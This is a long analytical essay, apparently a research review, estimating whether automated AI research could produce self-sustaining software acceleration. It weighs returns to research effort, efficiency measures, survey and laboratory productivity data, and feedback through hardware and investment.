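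Such a trial wouldn't need millions of AI researchers, because in the constant-elasticity function output per researcher depends on the ratio of compute to researchers. A team with a hundredth of its usual compute has the same ratio as a team a hundred times larger sharing the original chips. If the team with less compute works at a tenth of its usual speed, a hundred such teams would together achieve ten times as much as the original team, apart from any losses from duplicated work.

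A trial would have to cut compute by more than tenfold to show whether there is a limit to how far extra labour can raise research effort. Greenblatt's guess that a tenth of the compute makes research 2.5 times slower fits a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.4 on compute, which has no such limit. It fits a function with a σ of 0.7 and a weight of 0.29 just as well, under which unlimited labour would raise research effort no more than 19-fold. With a hundredth of the compute, research would be 6.3 times slower under the Cobb-Douglas function and 10.8 times slower under the function with a σ of 0.7.

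A short trial would probably make staff and compute look harder to substitute for each other than they are. Researchers who lose most of their chips for a month may just run fewer of the experiments they had already planned, but over a year they might develop methods that need less compute.

Ho and Whitfill also want tests of how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones, because small experiments can get around the bottleneck only if their results carry over. Very few organisations can afford to run these tests at the frontier. As a cheaper source of evidence, they suggest checking whether past advances came mostly from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few researchers as they moved between employers.

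## From past returns to automated researchers: which kind of efficiency counts

The threshold of 1 applies to the efficiency of running AI systems, but most estimates of r, including the 1.4 for image recognition, describe the efficiency of training them. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model but the finished model takes as much compute to run as before, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't run any more automated researchers.

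A laboratory can turn cheaper training into more research by training a smaller model that is as good as the old one and running more copies of it, or by spending the saving on a better model.

### More copies of the same researcher

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, calculate the effect of the first option from the Chinchilla finding that model size and training text should grow in proportion. Suppose a new method lets a model with half the parameters match the old one. Each piece of text then takes half as much compute to process, so the same chips can run twice as many copies. Training compute falls to a quarter, because the smaller model also needs half as much text. Two doublings of training efficiency therefore produce one doubling of running efficiency, so an r of 1.4 for training becomes 0.7 for running.

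Many other improvements speed up training and running about equally, so 0.7 is the low end. In image recognition the loss may be small, since Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a model fell about as fast as the compute needed to train one. Davidson and Houlden settle on an r of about 1, then raise it to between 1 and 2 because some techniques reduce the compute needed to run a finished model without affecting its training. These include pruning, which removes unneeded parameters, and quantisation, which stores parameters with less numerical precision. Davidson and Houlden don't measure how much these techniques add.

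### Better researchers

Developers put much of their software progress into building better models instead of running old ones more cheaply. Eth and Davidson (2025) therefore use a broader definition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, counting any improvement as one doubling of software if it raises AI systems' research output as much as doubling the number of copies would.

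They start from the vision estimate of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) and compare it with other fields. For algorithms in general, they combine a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. That gives an r of around 4, which they say needs particular caution. They think post-training and faster-running models could raise the vision figure by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities by another factor of two, so their best guess becomes 1 to 4. Allowing for a fixed stock of hardware lowers it to 0.5 to 2. They give no central value, but the geometric midpoint of that range is 1.

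Davidson and Houlden do arrive at a single value, through a series of adjustments.

| Step | Change | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | | 1.4 | Growth in efficiency and in authors |
| Better models, not just more copies | × 2 | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments (1.7) and studies of human productivity (2.5) |
| Post-training | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
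| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers get no larger scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measurements of progress in vision |
| Returns fall as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 | An assumed distance to the limits |

Individual steps change r a lot, but the upward and downward ones nearly cancel, so the final value is close to the starting one.

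The first adjustment matters most. In their calculation, half a doubling comes from lower running costs, and the other one and a half come from the better model doing more useful work with the same compute. Without that second contribution, the factor would be 0.5 instead of 2, and the series would end at 0.3 instead of 1.2. Three quarters of the factor therefore depends on how much a given gain in capability adds to research, and they have only indirect evidence for that.

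The step for experiment compute is a compromise between two cases. Their model gives labour and compute equal weight, so if useful experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, fixing compute would halve r from 4 to 2, and the final value would be about 0.8. They also argue that the number of experiments close to the size of the latest models hasn't grown, because the models have grown along with the supply of chips. In that case r would stay at 4 and the final value would be about 1.6.

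The step for hardware scale has the weakest basis. Davidson and Houlden compare Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month doubling time with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, and attribute the gap to larger hardware. But the gap may come from differences in method or from chance. Patel and Han's later experiments are a more direct comparison. In their small language models, newer recipes and data together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year at fixed compute. Measured in logs, that is about two fifths of the usual threefold rate. A cut of that size would make the final r about 0.9.

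For the last step, they assume that software can improve by about ten more orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero over that range. They expect software to gain three of those ten orders of magnitude by 2030.

They give r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, and spread the probability evenly across it on a log scale. That puts 58 per cent of the probability above 1, hence their estimate of a roughly 60 per cent chance of acceleration.

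### How fast, and how far?

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They assume that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher. From surveys of AI researchers and a simple model of research, they estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. After that, r determines whether progress speeds up further.

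In 57 per cent of the simulations, software alone produces at least three years of AI progress in one year, and in 18 per cent it produces at least ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, from hardware and software together. Half of that pace is attributed to software, so software must advance six times as fast as it does now to produce three years of progress in one.

The headline numbers depend little on r, because runs with a high r and runs with a low r roughly offset each other. With an r of 1, software progress would stay at its new pace, so an initial sixfold speed-up would be enough to fit three years of progress into one year, and a 20-fold speed-up would be enough for ten. Under the simulation's assumptions, the chances of speed-ups that large are 60 and 17 per cent, almost the same as the simulated results.

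In any single run, r makes a large difference. With the median speed-up of eight, the first year would bring four years of progress if r stayed at 1, but only about one if r were 0.4. The value of r also affects how far an acceleration can go. In another version of the simulation, the speed-up arrives gradually, the median r is 1.7 and software has further to go before it reaches its limits. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent.

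Even in the median case, progress accelerates only briefly. r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, or about two of the 11 orders of magnitude in their median estimate. From then on progress slows, though from a very high speed. They acknowledge that the distance to the limits is mostly guesswork. They estimate it from how much compute a human brain might use in a lifetime of learning and how much better than a brain a learning system might be.

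### What falling prices reveal about running costs

Measuring running efficiency directly would avoid having to convert from training efficiency. The most accessible evidence is the price companies charge to run a model that reaches a given test score. Epoch AI found that these prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins, and neither lets a fixed stock of chips run more automated researchers.

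Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time of six months for both kinds of efficiency, a value between two existing estimates. An informal analysis had found that the price of running language models of equal performance halved every 3.6 months, which they considered too fast for software alone. They considered the eight-month doubling time for training efficiency too slow because it leaves out post-training.

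In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes more carefully (results as reported by Tadepalli, 2026, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). They tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They attributed about a 1.3-fold fall in price a year to hardware that does more computing per dollar. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the remaining fall on GPQA Diamond was 3.22-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.54 to 6.75). Profit margins should affect these prices less than those of a laboratory's own products, because any cloud company can host open-weight models and competition pushes prices towards costs.

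A 3.22-fold annual gain is 1.17 log points, or a doubling about every seven months. That is close to the usual estimate for training, which suggests the two kinds of efficiency have grown at similar rates. But the evidence is thin, since it covers a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025, and the rate varies strongly with the score.

Some of the gain may also come from extra training compute, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. If the makers of these models increased training compute 4.5-fold a year, the rate at the frontier, and used all of the increase this way, running costs would fall between 2.1-fold and 4.5-fold a year without any new ideas. They probably used much of it to make better models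 instead. Still, adjusting for hardware prices doesn't remove this effect, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep adding training compute.

### Two conditions instead of one

Both papers from Forethought convert better models into an equivalent number of copies. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks this conversion fails when the difference in quality is large, because weak researchers, however many there are, cannot always replace a strong one. If they could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

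He therefore separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work each unit of compute used to run the AI produces on those tasks. Efficiency, unusually, also includes doing the same task better. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of work on one limits the value of work on the rest.

If only efficiency improves, AI does ever more of the tasks it can already do while people hold up the others. With L human researchers and a share α of tasks open to AI, research output can't exceed

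L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

however much AI labour is available. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. When AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about six times what the people would produce alone. When it can do 90 per cent, the ceiling is about 370 times.

If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. The ceiling rises, but the laboratory has no more workers with which to reach it. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

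efficiency returns = growth of running efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The first is the growth-ratio shortcut for r, applied to running efficiency. For research effort, Tadepalli uses growth in laboratory staff, which is 0.85 log points a year in one source and about 0.88 in another. He uses 0.86. For efficiency, he combines four estimates, and the last column of the table shows the efficiency returns each would give alone.

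| Source of the efficiency estimate | Log points a year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open-weight models | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers, 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 0.92 log points a year, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. If efficiency grew about 6 per cent more slowly, returns would fall to the threshold of 1.

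Studies of training still get half the weight. The lowest of the four figures, from the experiments that retrained LSTMs and transformers, is probably too low for this purpose. It leaves out better data and treats the transformer's whole advantage as dependent on scale, although part of that advantage already appeared in the smallest runs. Averaging only the other three figures would give returns of about 1.26.

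The choice of denominator matters even more. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year. This wider count is arguably the better match, since many companies produced the open-weight models in the price data, and it would raise efficiency returns to about 4.4. If experiment compute also counts as an input, effort grows by 1.15 log points a year and the returns fall to 0.8. The periods don't match either. For example, the vision estimate covers the decade to 2022, but he divides it by growth in staff since late 2022. Dividing the same rate of progress by growth in the number of computer vision authors gave an r of about 1.4.

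### Measuring the share of tasks that AI can do

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability growth from METR's time horizons. He assumes AI can do every task up to a certain length, measured by how long the task takes a person. The automated share of research then depends on how working hours divide between short and long tasks.

He estimates that division from METR's records of how long people took on 96 test tasks. For T above four hours, the share of working time spent on tasks longer than T falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the time horizon then automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60 per cent, of the work that only people could do before.

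The time horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year since 2023. Tadepalli credits software with 46 per cent of this, a share that he calculates from Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of training efficiency. Training efficiency therefore does count in his model, but it adds to the range of tasks that AI can do instead of the number of AI researchers. Capability returns are

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

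where 0.39 is 1 − σ.

To allow for uncertainty, he repeated both calculations 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Capability returns appear to be well above the threshold at baseline, but their median in the simulations is only 2.0. The baseline values for the distribution of task lengths and for σ are both on the favourable side of their ranges. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took longer than four hours, and starting the fit at one hour instead lowers the exponent from 1.31 to 0.52, which alone would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that no task can make up for another, would have a similar effect. With both changes, the returns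 would be about 0.5. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring, so AI may be able to do less of the real work than its time horizon suggests.

Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

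Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The model leaves out experiment compute, which probably makes the result too favourable to an explosion. In the other direction, the model would count an AI with better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient worker. The conditions describe the long run, so progress could speed up for a time even if one of them failed.

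### Why the true r may differ

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, return to the single-number model. The co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates based on counts of published authors, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. It calculates that if AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

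That calculation uses the average of the fitted exponents, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Economists usually find crowding instead, which means a λ below 1. With the same ratio of λ to β but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years. The calculation also assumes that progress starts at today's pace. But Chan and colleagues also estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and a sudden increase of that kind would make the first doublings much quicker.

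Their supplementary notes list reasons why r itself might be wrong. A proper measure would combine training and running efficiency, but there is no agreed way to weight them. r would also be lower on fixed hardware if some past progress depended on growing compute. This is the best supported of their reasons for a lower r, because of the retraining experiments.

Including post-training could raise r, but the adjustment isn't as simple as multiplying by a factor, because the researchers and compute used in post-training also belong in the denominator. Using author counts could bias r in either direction.

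Economists have tested the law of motion mostly on growth of a few per cent a year, so it may also fail with a very large workforce. A sudden increase in AI labour might then have a much smaller immediate effect than the law predicts, which would change forecasts of speed more than the estimate of r.

Chan and colleagues also argue that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. They conclude that gains in capability could be worth more than the simple model assumes, which would raise r. Tadepalli starts from nearly the same observation, but acceleration is harder to achieve in his model because better AI can't make up for too few AI workers. For Chan and colleagues, a more capable system can be equivalent to many extra researchers. In Tadepalli's model, it mainly takes over tasks that used to need people, and the laboratory still has to find the compute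 to do them.

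## The 2026 feedback test: how much each gain in capability adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues based their September 2026 condition for self-sustaining acceleration on how much a laboratory's research effort grows when its models improve. They doubt that anyone understands AI well enough to write down how people, AI systems and experiments combine in research, but a laboratory might still be able to measure this growth. Their condition therefore doesn't require them to decide whether better AI is equivalent to more researchers or mainly takes over more tasks.

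### A loop with three links

In the simple model where AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues break this step in two. Better software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort, which then produces better software. In the notation used so far, progress accelerates if

r · m · k > 1

- r is the returns to research effort.
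- m is the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- k is the number of ECI points that models gain when efficiency grows by one log point, or about 2.7-fold.

The three numbers multiply because research effort is now proportional to A^(m·k), with staff and chips held fixed. Substituting this into the law of motion gives

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ·m·k − β)

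and the exponent is positive when (λ/β) · m · k is above 1. The simple model is the special case where m · k = 1. The arbitrary units of the ECI don't matter, because if Epoch AI doubled every score, k would double and m would halve.

### How to measure each link

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r with the growth-ratio shortcut. They calculate growth in effort by averaging the growth in staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by the laboratory's spending on each. A laboratory could also calculate it by subtracting the growth in the prices of what it buys from the growth in its total research spending. But nobody publishes a suitable price index, and an ordinary one would be misleading because chips get cheaper while researchers don't.

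Cunningham and colleagues estimate k from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. This works if efficiency and compute affect capability only through their product, effective compute, because doubling either one then has the same effect. The experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest that this isn't quite true, but they still consider k the best measured of the three.

m is the hardest to measure. The direct approach is to study how much AI speeds up whole research projects. Ideally, a laboratory would give randomly chosen teams a better model and compare their progress with that of teams using the old one.

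One can estimate m indirectly from a laboratory's budget. If the laboratory spends its money efficiently, and a share S of its research spending goes on running AI researchers, then 1 per cent more AI labour adds about S per cent to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with an estimate that one ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more compute for running the AI, so m is S multiplied by 0.15 to 0.3. The 15 to 30 per cent estimate is old and combines results from two studies with different tasks and models, and no laboratory publishes S.

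### The calibration: 15 per cent against 9

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They set k at 6.5. The condition then becomes

m > 1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from one to the other had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

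For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues consider a longer stretch of progress. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming agent, Claude Code. There was no convincing evidence then that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had increased their output fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is probably not self-sustaining yet.

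At 9 per cent, the product r · m · k is about 0.56, which would still affect the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6 and a laboratory's staff and chips stay fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes 52 per cent longer than the last when AI adds nothing to research, but only 20 per cent longer when the product is 0.56.

The average may also understate the current value of m. Cunningham and colleagues think m has been rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, m would already be 15 per cent.

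The starting point matters less. If AI already raised output by 30 per cent in February 2025, the later gain was about threefold, or 7 per cent a point. If it slowed engineers down by a sixth, the gain was 10 per cent a point. The calculation also combines a fourfold estimate for Claude Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the gain per point is smaller.

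### How easily the bar moves

The value of r is much less certain than the calibration suggests. The estimate that efficiency grows threefold a year comes from data that end in 2023, and Ho's later best guess was tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold while effort still triples, r rises to 2.1 and the bar falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent from Anthropic's survey. The table shows how the bar changes with the two growth rates when k is held at 6.5.

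| Growth of efficiency per year | Growth of effort per year | r | Rise in effort needed per ECI point | Equivalent gain over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% | 5.6-fold |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% | 37-fold |

However, a bar of 7 per cent is hard to reconcile with Claude's scores. At 6.5 ECI points per log point of efficiency, tenfold annual growth in efficiency would add 15 points a year. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, or roughly 12 a year, and some of those probably came from larger training runs. Tenfold growth therefore implies a lower k, which raises the bar again.

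There is reason to expect a lower k anyway. Cunningham and colleagues took 6.5 from a regression of models' ECI scores on training compute. If the regression leaves out release dates, it counts some of the gains from better software as gains from compute, as a similar estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues did.

We can avoid this problem by using the product of r and k, which equals the number of ECI points that better software adds in a year, divided by the growth of effort. If software accounted for all of the 12 ECI points Claude gains each year while effort tripled, the bar would be 9 per cent, almost exactly what the survey implies. If software accounted for half of them, the bar would be 18 per cent. The comparison therefore depends on how much of the recent progress came from software, which outsiders don't know.

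Effort has probably more than tripled each year as well, because the threefold figure counts only staff and chips and omits the fourfold rise in what researchers produce, which is also a rise in effort. It would be inconsistent to use the survey's large gain for m and ignore it when calculating r. If the fourfold rise took 16 months and applied to everything that goes into research, effort would have grown about 8.5-fold a year. In that case, r would be about 1.1 even with tenfold growth in efficiency, and the bar would be back at 14 per cent.

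This correction could be too large, because the shortcut underestimates r when effort has only recently surged. Some of the research that AI made possible in 2026 won't have shown up in released models yet.

### What workers say AI adds

The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. Anthropic asked them how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

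METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers at many organisations similar questions between February and April. The survey distinguished between speed and value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project. The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work, depending on how METR phrased the question.

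One question also asked about other years, and the median answers were 1.3-fold for March 2025, twofold for March 2026 and 2.5-fold for March 2027. The first two imply growth of about 54 per cent in a year, or 3.7 per cent per ECI point if the models these workers used gained 12 points over that year, as Claude did. Workers expect a slower rise of 25 per cent over the next year, so their answers support the idea that AI adds more than it used to, but not that its contribution is growing faster.

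Even these lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who gave values of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about an earlier METR experiment in which AI slowed experienced programmers by about 20 per cent. Those programmers had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied.

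A newer experiment would be better evidence, but METR (2026) considers the data from its latest one unreliable. Since August 2025, many more developers have declined to take part because they don't want to work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so the experiment probably understates its benefit, whereas the surveys probably overstate it.

Research effort includes experiment compute as well as researchers' output, so a gain in that output raises total effort by a smaller factor. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's central case, a fourfold gain in output raises effort only 1.6-fold.

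| Gain in researchers' output over 16 ECI points | Rise in effort per point if labour is the only input | The same, if labour's weight is one third |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Anthropic's poll) | 9% | 2.9% |
| 2-fold (METR's survey, upper value) | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 1.4-fold (METR's survey, lower value) | 2.1% | 0.7% |

Only the top figure in the middle column clears even the 7 per cent bar. AI would have to raise researchers' output more than 30-fold to reach that bar if labour's weight is one third.

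Anthropic's assessment of its overall pace also points to a modest gain. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. If "twice as fast" refers to research effort, m is below 4.4 per cent. If it refers to the pace of progress, m could be as high as 7.5 per cent, because crowding means that doubling the pace takes about 3.2 times the effort when λ is 0.6.

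### What the laboratories have measured

AI companies have also published records of what their own systems do, and the table lists several. I know of no independent check on any of these.

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 1 (2024, as the baseline) | 8 times as many (second quarter of 2026) |
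| Claude's success rate on open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) |
| How often Claude's next research step beats a person's | 51% (November 2025 model) | 64% (April 2026 model) |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3-fold (May 2025) | About 52-fold (April 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
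| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents | 1 (as the baseline) | 100 times as large (six months later, July 2026) |

Every measure has risen sharply, but none of them is m. Anthropic says lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, because they measure quantity rather than quality. More code also creates more work for reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

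The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, since choosing what to try next is a large part of research. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher was about to go off course, and had various models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's decision. Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so the score of 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51 per cent is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same moments.

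The measure closest to AI's share of research is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses levels devised by Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that these run from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26 per cent of the work was at AL4, more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

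IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes how Anthropic calculated it. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation levels. Neither assessment is independent, but a constant bias would affect the level of the index more than its growth.

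Part of the jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months may come from the way the scale works rather than from an equally large increase in AI's contribution. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a moderate improvement could have moved a quarter of it over the threshold. The share could also rise because Claude does extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August.

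The index doesn't measure how much time people save, so it is far from a measure of research effort. If people spent no time on the 26 per cent that Claude leads, and the rest took as long as before, they could get through about 1.35 times as much work. For a fourfold gain, they would also have to finish the other 74 per cent in about a third of the usual time. That isn't impossible, since Claude helps with most of it.

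OpenAI's hundredfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from the company's announcement of GPT-5.6, describes a rise in a share, so the share must have started at 1 per cent or less. We don't know whether it rose from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. If coding agents now use 20 per cent of research compute, and compute makes up two thirds of research spending, then about 13 per cent of the research budget would go to AI labour, and the budget method would put m between 2 and 4 per cent. For m to reach the 15 per cent bar, OpenAI would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers, or between a quarter and a half for the 7 per cent bar.

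The same figure also implies faster growth in research effort. If coding agents had taken an average of 5 per cent of research spending while their use grew at that pace, total effort would have grown about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. With efficiency growing tenfold, that would raise the threshold from 7 to 10 per cent. Growth this fast can't last long, because a share above 1 per cent would pass 100 per cent if it rose another hundredfold.

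The records are good evidence that AI contributes more to research than it did in 2025, and that m has risen. The budget method, METR's survey and Anthropic's view of its own pace all suggest that m is still in the low to mid single digits, but they share some weak assumptions and none measures m directly.

### Feedback through hardware and investment

So far, the test has held chips fixed. But better AI also brings in money to buy more chips, and may help engineers design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these feedback loops as an "innovation network" of several research fields. Each field has its own equation for progress, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

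Two fields that would each slow down alone can accelerate together if each helps the other. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the flow of new software improvements by 0.8 per cent, which is 0.2 short of the 1 per cent needed to sustain the pace. The corresponding figure for hardware is 0.6, a shortfall of 0.4. Suppose also that a 1 per cent improvement in either field raises the flow of improvements in the other by 0.3 per cent. Progress accelerates when the product of these two cross-effects exceeds the product of the shortfalls. Here the products are 0.09 and 0.08, so both fields accelerate. With cross-effects of 0.25 each, the first product falls to about 0.06 and they don't. For more than two fields, progress accelerates when the largest eigenvalue of the table of all the effects exceeds 1.

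Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, which no laboratory has reported. They find that bottlenecks don't change the outcome as long as automation spreads fast enough, but how fast it will spread is a major uncertainty.

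Cunningham and colleagues apply the same approach to AI capability. Leaving out the effect of data, and writing b for the proportional rise in a company's budget when its models gain one ECI point, their condition becomes

r·m·k + b·k + b·k·r·s > 1

where s is the share of research spending that goes on compute. The second term comes from buying more training compute, and the third from buying more compute for experiments and AI researchers. With r at 1, k at 6.5, m at 9 per cent and s at two thirds, the first term is 0.56, and a b of 4 per cent would be enough to push the total above 1.

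That seems well within reach. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. If capability grows by 12 ECI points a year and causes all of the revenue growth, b is about 9 per cent and the total is 1.6. If m is 4.4 per cent, the total is still about 1.3. On these numbers, the case for acceleration is much stronger when companies can keep buying chips than when only software improves.

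But capability surely isn't responsible for all the growth in revenue, since customers also find new uses for existing models. Laboratories pay for much of their research with investors' money, which depends on expectations. The formula also assumes that the stock of compute responds fully to a larger budget and that chip prices don't rise, which is more realistic for one company than for the whole industry. Power and land may be harder to buy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They expect these loops to work more slowly than one that runs through software alone, because factories and data centres take time to build.

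### Better at research, or better at everything?

The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score, but the software loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capability, which helps AI systems improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which makes them useful in the rest of the economy. If a laboratory trains its models mainly to write and optimise code, narrow capability could accelerate while broad capability doesn't.

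For broad capability to accelerate too, efficiency gains must keep improving it. Suppose doubling efficiency raises broad capability by 10 per cent now, by 8 per cent the next time and by 6 per cent the time after that. Efficiency may then double faster and faster while broad capability grows no faster than before. This could happen if general skills need data that better algorithms can't replace, such as records of how people handle unfamiliar problems at work.

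The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* takes a similar view. It challenges the common assumption that AI far better than people in every field would arrive soon after AI research is automated, and argues that the industry has turned from general intelligence towards coding and AI research. Its conclusion could hold even if the software loop is very strong, so measuring an acceleration in algorithms wouldn't tell us how soon the wider economy would change.

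The narrow loop could also stall by itself if AI helps with only some parts of AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55 per cent, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it infinitely efficient gives only a twofold gain, and any further progress must come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Similarly, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

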